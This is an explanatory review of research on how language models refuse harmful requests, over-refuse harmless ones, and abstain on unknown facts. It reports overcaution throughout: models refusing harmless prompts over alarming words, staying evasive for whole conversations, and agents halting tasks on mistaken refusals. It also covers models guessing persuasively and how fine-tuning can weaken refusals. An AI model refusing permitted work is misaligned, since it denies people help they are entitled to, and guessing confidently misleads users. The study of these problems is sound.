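Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest.

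| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 950 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 50 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

About 95% of this model's refusals are mistakes, although it refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones. For at least half of its refusals to be right, it would have to refuse no more than about one harmless request in 1,050.

Whether the model should refuse less also depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose a change in training lowered *B* from 2% to 1% but also lowered *H* from 95% to 90%. It would prevent 9,990 mistaken refusals and allow 50 more harmful answers. The change would be worthwhile only if one harmful answer does less damage than about 200 mistaken refusals, which may be true for rude jokes but not for help with weapons.

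Published over-refusal rates can't go directly into this formula, because most tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous. If 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, and a model refuses 20% of those and none of the others, it would refuse about 20% of the requests in such a test, but its overall *B* would be only 0.2%.

*H* alone has become less informative. In the system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports that its recent models perform almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that this test is no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety.

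### What raters rewarded

InstructGPT, whose raters put helpfulness first, did not learn to refuse harmful requests reliably. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it follows most instructions, even potentially harmful ones. They first asked contractors whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the answer. For example, a toxic sentence may be harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity detector.

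Anthropic trained models directly for harmlessness. For their main experiments, Bai and colleagues collected about 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into using toxic language or helping with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two answers, and the reward model was trained to score the other one higher.

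The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, probably because the answer that best serves a harmful request is usually the most harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets could do well on both, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportion of each. Language models trained on both sets were much harder to provoke into harmful answers than those trained on helpfulness alone. Since both groups went through RLHF, the difference probably comes from the harmlessness comparisons.

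Early versions gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these models had been over-optimized for harmlessness and trained too little for helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing a harmful request and declining to answer, whereas a helpful answer requires knowledge and skill.

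The way the researchers collected data made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from it, so the later turns rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that could explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, but the model mainly learned from this data what to avoid. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

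### Evasive answers and Constitutional AI

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced their earlier assistant's evasiveness to its raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

Their alternative begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on these rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers. An AI judge then chose the less harmful of two answers on 182,831 prompts, using one of 16 principles each time. The researchers combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train the reward model for reinforcement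 learning.

The resulting model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than the models trained on human harmlessness comparisons. However, a new rule required them to prefer an answer that explained itself over one that evaded the question when both were equally harmless. Under this rule, the gap in harmlessness between the RLHF models trained with and without harmlessness data was much smaller than in the earlier study. The harmlessness rating of the model trained with such data fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it became more evasive.

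The researchers attribute the smaller gap to the new rule, though they had also hired evaluators from a different company. Either way, a harmlessness rating depends on whether raters count "I can't answer that" as a good answer. When the researchers trained the model too long against an AI judge, it became overly harsh or used stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### XSTest

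*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test of over-refusal, checks whether models react to alarming words instead of to what the user means. It contains 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program. Other types cover violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, made by slightly changing the harmless ones, to catch models that answer everything.

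Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a full refusal if it only suggested alternatives, and as a partial refusal if it both refused and helped. Many partial refusals contradicted themselves, for example by warning that killing time at the airport was unsafe and then suggesting ways to do it.

| Model | Harmless questions: full + partial refusals | Harmful questions: full + partial refusals |
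| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |

These models all date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. Llama 2 and GPT-4 had almost identical results on the harmful questions but differed on the harmless ones. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%, so most of those refusals depended on the prompt, which Meta removed after this and other criticism.

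With that prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a game or a sport. Without it, the model explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers. GPT-4's mistakes were concentrated in questions about fictional characters' private details. It fully refused 52% of those questions.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to react to particular words. If "killing" was mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could do well in training by refusing whenever the word appeared. The researchers couldn't confirm this because Meta had not published the safety training data. But the explanation fits the pattern of errors and would also explain why Llama 2 over-refused more than the much smaller Mistral model.

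Automatic grading also introduced errors. A program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counted refusals in 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to harmless questions, while people counted them in 8.4%. The program treated one answer as a refusal because it began by expressing sympathy for a user's dead hamster. It also found refusals in only 67% of the answers that Mistral gave to harmful questions with its safety prompt, while people found full or partial refusals in 96.5%. GPT-4 was a better grader in some respects, but it missed most partial refusals and declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful answers. Both automatic methods ranked the models in the same order as people did, so they are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a particular model refuses.

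### OR-Bench

By 2024, leading models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that sounded risky but were meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This left about 80,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers added 600 harmful ones as a control.

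The three-model jury approved 96% of the prompts that experts considered safe, but also 16% of those that experts considered harmful. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the approved prompts would be harmful, or roughly 1,450 out of 80,000. Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 10% were harmful before the vote, so the number is probably smaller.

Such errors matter more in the hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, which the researchers chose because at least three of the leading models had refused them. Models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. If harmful prompts were ten times as likely as safe ones to be refused by that many models, they would make up about 16% of the hard subset, compared with 1.8% of the full set, unless a later check removed them. Some of the "over-refusals" on that subset may therefore be correct refusals.

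| Model family | Earlier version: hard prompts refused | Later version: hard prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (0301) | 12.7% (0125) |
| Llama, 70B | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 91.0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (Gemini 1.0) | 88.0% (Gemini 1.5) |

The selection method exaggerates these rates for models whose own refusals helped decide which prompts were hard, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused prompts even though it was one of the three jurors that had judged them safe. The other two may often have outvoted it, but a model may also recognise a prompt as harmless when asked to judge it and still refuse to answer it.

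Across 32 models, the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more of one generally refused more of the other. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, refused far fewer harmless prompts but only 62% of harmful ones. Still, the GPT-4 models refused harmless prompts at a similar rate to that model and refused many more harmful ones. The correlation compares finished models, so it can't show what any particular kind of training did.

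A system prompt can produce the same trade-off. When Cui and colleagues instructed the later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. The same instruction gave Mistral Large a larger gain in safety relative to the increase in mistaken refusals.

### The same training, opposite effects

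Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models that were already assistants and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. They measured *B* and *H* as defined above, so a low *H* doesn't mean that a model complied with the remaining harmful requests. The researchers examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and judged 25 of them to be harmful. The others were mixed refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

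When trained only on examples of refusals, three of the five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Mixing in helpful answers worked much better. For each model, the researchers tried several mixtures and picked the one with the lowest *B* among those where *H* reached 90%. They then continued training with DPO on 10,000 harmful prompts, where the preferred answer was a refusal, and 10,000 harmless prompts, where the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected one was a refusal.

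| Model | Start: *B* / *H* | After SFT: *B* / *H* | After DPO: *B* / *H* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO made Llama refuse more harmful and more harmless prompts, and made three other models refuse fewer of both. The fifth model, Fanar, improved on both measures with SFT, but the researchers did not directly measure this version of DPO on it. Llama and the smaller Qwen model had almost identical refusal rates before DPO, so their starting rates can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

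Chance may account for part of the difference. Two Llama runs on another version of the DPO data differed only in the intended order of the examples, yet one ended with *B* at 29.5% and the other at 74.8%. Zbib and colleagues could not confirm that the software had kept that order, and each result comes from a single run. Their automatic grader matched the final human labels only 88.7% of the time, so the smaller changes in the table are uncertain.

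After SFT, the larger Qwen model refused about 1,160 harmful prompts and 2,010 harmless ones, so about 63% of its refusals were mistakes, up from about half before training. A developer who looked only at *H*, which rose from 69.9% to 92.4%, would miss this. Whether the model improved overall depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful prompt compared with refusing a harmless one.

### Filters around the model

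Content filters like ChatGPT's add refusals of their own. If a filter blocks a share *f* of some kind of request and the model independently refuses a share *m* of what remains, users see a refusal rate of

1 − (1 − *f*) · (1 − *m*)

This applies to both harmful and harmless requests. A filter that blocks 80% of harmful requests raises the refusal rate for them from the model's 95% to 99%. If it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it raises the refusal rate for those from 2% to almost 3%, which is nearly 10,000 more mistaken refusals per million requests in the earlier example. In practice the filter and the model won't be fully independent, since the same alarming words may trigger both.

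Developers can build more selective systems. Chang and colleagues propose one that lets the model answer, then compares the answer with an estimate of whether the request is harmful. If the two conflict, the system replaces a harmful answer with a fixed refusal, or has the model try again after an unnecessary refusal. The model's parameters stay the same, so a change in the responses users see does not necessarily come from training.

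Adding a filter can make a system refuse fewer requests. Zbib and colleagues added Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to their five models. On the untrained version of Fanar, it cut the refusal rate for harmless requests (*B*) from 28.8% to 5.4% and raised the rate for harmful ones (*H*) from 74.7% to 82.2%. After SFT, it lowered *H* for the other four models, by up to 10.4 percentage points. Blocking requests can't lower either rate, so the filter must have replaced some refusals with answers. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic, which may explain some of the poor results.

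### Safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which someone might make for a good or a bad purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 answered one technical question in full but refused a differently worded request for the same information. The wording changed the apparent intent, but the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

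Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without risky details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = (helpfulness) × (safety)

with both scores between 0 and 1. Safety measures how well the answer follows a written policy, with severe violations scoring 0 and mild ones somewhere in between. Helpfulness counts either doing what the user asked or serving the user's underlying goals in another way. The scores below are illustrative.

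| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions for serious harm | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a mild violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A one-line refusal now gets very little reward, whereas the harmlessness training of 2022 rewarded it highly. But the last row shows that, because the two scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation, even though OpenAI says it aims to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that Chang and colleagues describe, trains a separate model to score harm and maximises helpfulness while keeping that score within a limit.

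Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. Three to five human reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
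| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are the better evidence because only the safety training differed between them. Safe-completions made answers clearly more helpful without making them less safe. Reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe.

Automatic grading gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a plain refusal scored 1 on that scale, general safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model could gain a point or two just by refusing more politely and at greater length. The human reviewers' preferences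 don't depend on that scale.

On malicious requests for help with illicit acts, however, the model trained with safe-completions produced slightly more unsafe answers than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe, as would be expected if mild violations can still earn a good reward, but they did not test this explanation.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point. Among unsafe answers, the share that could cause moderate or high harm was 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking and 42.7% for o3. A binary refusal rate would not show this difference, because it counts a vague hint and a full set of instructions as the same failure.

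### Whether refusals carry over

Training in one form of a language may only partly protect users of another. All the harmful examples that Zbib and colleagues used for training were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They then tested the models on Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters.

| Model | Arabizi *H*: before → after SFT | Arabizi *B*: before → after SFT |
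| --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 70.0% → 74.8% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 43.8% → 53.3% | 3.3% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% → 88.6% | 49.6% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.9% → 34.8% | 14.6% → 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% → 43.3% | 8.3% → 11.2% |

All five models refused more harmful Arabizi prompts after training, but none reached the 90% or more they refused on the main test in Standard Arabic. Fanar and the Qwen models failed to refuse about half or more of the harmful prompts. A single refusal rate would make ALLaM and Llama look safe, even though they refused around half of the harmless prompts.

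The Arabizi figures are less certain than the others. The researchers converted existing prompts into Arabizi, and annotators judged only 22 of the 30 they checked to be natural or mostly natural. The grader's accuracy also dropped to 77.5% on Arabizi. Egyptian and Levantine Arabic caused smaller problems for the models before training, so refusals seem to carry over better to dialects than to a different script.

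XSTest and OR-Bench use single prompts, so neither measures how a model behaves later in a conversation. A test would need to include harmless requests after harmful ones to detect the lasting evasiveness of Anthropic's first harmless assistant.

Agents use software to carry out tasks in many steps, so even a low over-refusal rate can interrupt many of their tasks. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing at each of 50 steps, it would stop at least once in 64% of tasks. Agents' refusals are also harder to grade. An agent might refuse politely after it has already done something harmful, or agree to a harmful task and then fail to do it. The graders described above would misjudge both cases because they read only the text of an answer.

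Later training can also weaken refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Zbib and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce a model's safety. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents therefore can't rely on the refusal rates measured by the original developer, and needs to measure again how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

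### Why refusals can be fragile

*ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that safety based on refusals can be shallow and brittle, often depending on surface behaviour. One explanation is that training mostly changes an answer's opening words. A model writes one token at a time, so once it has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", those words largely determine the rest of the answer.

The formula for ideal RLHF shows how training could change only the opening words of an answer. Suppose the reward model gives every refusal of a harmful request the same high score and every other answer the same low score. Training then multiplies the probability of every refusal by one factor and that of every other answer by a smaller one, so the relative probabilities within each group don't change. If the opening words determine which group an answer belongs to, training changes only the probabilities of those words. After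 any other opening, the model continues as it would have before training. Changing anything else would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

Real reward models also distinguish good refusals from bad ones, so real training changes more than this. But the example may help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. If most of the new examples begin by helping the user, they could make refusing less likely from the first word onwards. Safe-completion training should be less prone to this problem, because it also rewards differences in what comes after the opening. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether their models kept this behaviour after further training.

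Researchers also disagree about how models represent refusal internally. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal, so strengthening it made the model refuse even harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that this account is incomplete. They used 11 sets of prompts that called for different kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, asking for missing information or admitting to having no body. For each set, they subtracted the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on prompts it should decline.

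In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the resulting directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

These values are hard to interpret because most of the directions came from subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which makes them look alike. Let *u* and *v* be the averages for two kinds of refusal and *w* the shared average for harmless prompts, all measured from a common centre. If the three were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity of *u* − *w* and *v* − *w* would be 0.5. So a similarity of about 0.5 doesn't by itself show that two kinds of refusal have anything in common.

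Strengthening the directions gives more direct evidence. In all three models that Joad and colleagues tested, every direction had much the same effect on refusals, which rose together for harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more details. The shared average might also explain part of this similarity, but the direction from XSTest, which did not use the shared set of harmless prompts, behaved similarly.

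Suppressing the safety direction had less uniform effects. Safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or asked for something it couldn't do. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of internal features, and that each kind also has features of its own. The one-direction account therefore describes well how to make these models refuse more, but it doesn't explain everything that leads them to refuse.

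Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. Chang and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues that distinguishes a model's internal signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal. If so, a model could refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. More examples of harmful requests would do little to correct this error, but comparisons that reward the model for answering harmless requests that contain alarming words would target it directly.

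## Recognising questions the model cannot answer

A model may also decline a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer, or because no answer exists. Researchers call this abstention, a term that usually also covers asking for a missing detail or correcting a mistaken assumption. In *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu and his co-authors treated abstention as a single ability, unlocked by RLHF, to tell what the model knows from what it doesn't. Their example, questions about events after June 2021, covers only one of several situations in which a model should abstain.

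### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What the model has to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event after the training cutoff | Who won last month's election? | The event is more recent than its training data |
| An invented person or thing | What can you tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*? | The name matches nothing it has learned about |
| A real but obscure fact | Who played flute on "Living in the Material World"? | It has not retained this particular fact |
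| A false premise or missing information | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | The question contains a mistake or leaves out something essential |

The invented animal and the flute player come from tests in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), and the Orwell question comes from a larger collection in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). *AbstentionBench* also gives an example of a question with missing information, in which a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

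A model can handle many questions about recent events by replying that its training data ends in June 2021 whenever a question mentions a later date. This rule compares two dates and uses no information about what else the model knows. It doesn't help with the flute player, because the album came out in 1973, or with Orwell or the dog. It also misses some questions about recent events, such as "Who is the prime minister?", because they contain no date.

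A single model's results can differ widely between these cases. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 95% of questions whose answers had probably changed since its training, but on only 53% of questions with a false premise. The 95% figure is uncertain, because it fell to 74% on a smaller sample of the same material. They also found that the further training used to produce Tülu 3 made models abstain too often on questions about recent events. This could easily happen if a model learned a stock phrase about its cutoff date and used it even on questions it could have answered.

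A model can even profess ignorance more often on subjects it knows better. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, in which speakers often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a confident answer. The model used such expressions in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The paper calls the difference suggestive because it comes from a single training run, but it is a good reason not to treat "I don't know" as proof that a model has detected a gap in its knowledge.

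### Testing the claim about RLHF

InstructGPT is the closest relative of ChatGPT for which OpenAI published detailed results. When a prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply to use unless completely certain, InstructGPT chose it more readily than GPT-3 did. But the SFT model seems to have chosen it more readily still. The figures given earlier for the largest models on TruthfulQA can be split into three groups:

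| Answers with that prompt | SFT | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True and informative | 21% | 32% |
| True but uninformative, such as "I have no comment" | 64% | 29% |
| False | 15% | 39% |

RLHF raised the share of useful true answers by 11 points and the share of false answers by 24 points. A model that had learned to tell what it knows from what it doesn't should have gained useful answers without so many new errors. Even allowing for the mismatched SFT baseline, these results are the opposite of what we would expect if Fu and colleagues' claim were right.

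Tülu 3 provides some evidence in favour of preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested its checkpoints on a broad mix of answerable and unanswerable questions:

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstains when it should | 8B: accuracy on answerable questions | 70B: abstains when it should | 70B: accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
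| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO raised average abstention by 10 points at both model sizes. Some of this increase may reflect a change in style, because the model that graded the answers also counted caveats and summaries of several viewpoints as abstention. DPO can make answers longer and more qualified without making the trained model any better at detecting what it doesn't know. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions.

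One example in Fu and colleagues' essay fits poorly with their claim. ChatGPT insisted that 3599 was prime even while acknowledging that it equals 59 × 61, so it had the information it needed to withdraw the false statement but did not.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team that developed ChatGPT. In a 2023 talk, he gave a reason to expect reinforcement learning to help with abstention, which could answer the "(why?)" in Fu and colleagues' table. As The Decoder reported it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

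1. Pretraining gives a model a store of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it what to do with them.
2. If an example answer contains a fact that the model lacks, imitating it teaches the model to assert things it does not know.
3. People who write examples usually can't tell which facts the model has, so they can't avoid this.
4. The model has some internal sense of whether it knows an answer, at least for simple questions.
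5. Examples can teach a model how to express doubt, but not when. Reinforcement learning can teach it when.

Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to report what it has learned. Suppose another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the film is missing from the pretraining data. The answer is correct, but the model learns to produce a plausible title, which encourages it to make things up.

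Schulman also told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that ChatGPT made things up less than earlier models did and had "a little more self-awareness". He gave no measurements to support this impression.

### Training on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts leads to errors. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

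They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size and tested it on other questions. The table compares two of these sets. Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which happened after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions: early stopping → 50 passes | Accuracy on questions the base model consistently got right |
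| --- | --- | --- |
| Ones the model sometimes got right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Ones the model never got right | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After memorising unknown facts, the model missed 44% of the questions that it had consistently got right before fine-tuning. Across training sets with different mixtures, a simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K* − 8.3 · *U*

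Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The pattern also held for kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder, which suggests that it had picked up a general habit of guessing.

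The damage depends heavily on how long training lasts. When training stopped early, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. So Schulman was right that imitation can teach a model to make things up, but a developer can largely prevent it by stopping training early or filtering the data. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta checked Llama 3's instruction data against what the model already knew. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues used one model, short answers and SFT alone, so the size of the effect in a full assistant is uncertain.

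OpenAI's results also seem to conflict with the idea that SFT causes the problem and reinforcement learning fixes it, since InstructGPT made things up more often than the SFT model. But that test checked whether answers were faithful to a given text, whereas Schulman was talking about facts stored in the model.

Later studies have looked at how the damage arises. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered questions that were unfamiliar to it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises other work which found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kang's result also suggests a remedy, since a model trained on examples that answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should learn to do the same.

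### Internal signals of known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal sense of knowing in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. For each feature they calculated

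*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

where *f* is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A score of 1 would mean that the feature was active on every unknown name and no known one.

Some features separated the two groups well for all four types of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. A model may therefore recognise some recent things as unfamiliar without using a date.

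These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer almost every time, and it could also decline questions about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use that feature's direction, it declined much less often. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, which supports Fu and colleagues' view that the ability was already in the model.

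The intervention was strong, at about twice the usual size of the model's activity at that layer, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training created the connection. Google had included training examples that encourage Gemma 2 to decline when it might otherwise make something up, so RLHF may not have been necessary.

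A model may also recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. For example, it may know a great deal about George Harrison but not who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A signal for unfamiliar names should therefore work better on questions about invented animals than on questions about obscure facts concerning famous people. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge, though they also found features that predicted wrong answers.

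Chen and colleagues offer weaker evidence that base models register the limits of their knowledge. They compared 92 prompts about real events in Chinese history with 92 about invented events and 92 that gave real people invented deeds. Their model's perplexity averaged 31 on the real events, 75 on the invented ones and 133 on the mixtures, such as a famous poet presenting the art of flying. Perplexity distinguished real history from invented history in six of the eight models tested, but none reliably expressed doubt about the inventions. High perplexity doesn't necessarily indicate ignorance, though, because the claim about flying would surprise even someone who knows a lot about the poet.

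The researchers conclude that models need explicit training "such as RLHF" to say "I don't know". Their results support the need for some kind of explicit training but do not show that it has to be RLHF, because none of the eight models had gone through RLHF or SFT.

### Teaching a model when to decline

SFT alone can teach a model to decline selectively. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, results on new questions changed as follows:

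| Response | Original answers | Unknown answers replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 41.3% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about 35 percentage points and the share of right answers by about 7. If the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, the second would have been right on only 16% of the questions it declined, compared with 62% of those it answered. It had learned to tell which questions it was likely to know the answer to, even when it had not seen them in training. Fu and colleagues credited this ability to RLHF, but this model was trained without RLHF.

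The result also weakens Schulman's claim that examples can't teach a model when to express doubt. Examples can do this if someone first measures which questions the model can already answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did with 170 answers per question. R-Tuning, a 2023 method from Zhang and colleagues, used the same general idea to train models to answer questions they were confident about and decline the rest. Accuracy rose on the questions they answered.

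A practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to work out in advance what the model knows, because the model answers each training question itself and the reward depends on that answer. But the reward has to be higher for an honest "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. Schulman doubted that OpenAI's reward model could do this well. According to The Decoder, he said that it predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. Raters sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, so they approved "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers were harder to judge because they often mixed correct and incorrect statements.

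His argument therefore supports rewarding accuracy more than it explains what ordinary RLHF had already achieved. Rewards can in principle teach a model when to decline to answer, but rewards based on human preference may also teach it to guess persuasively.

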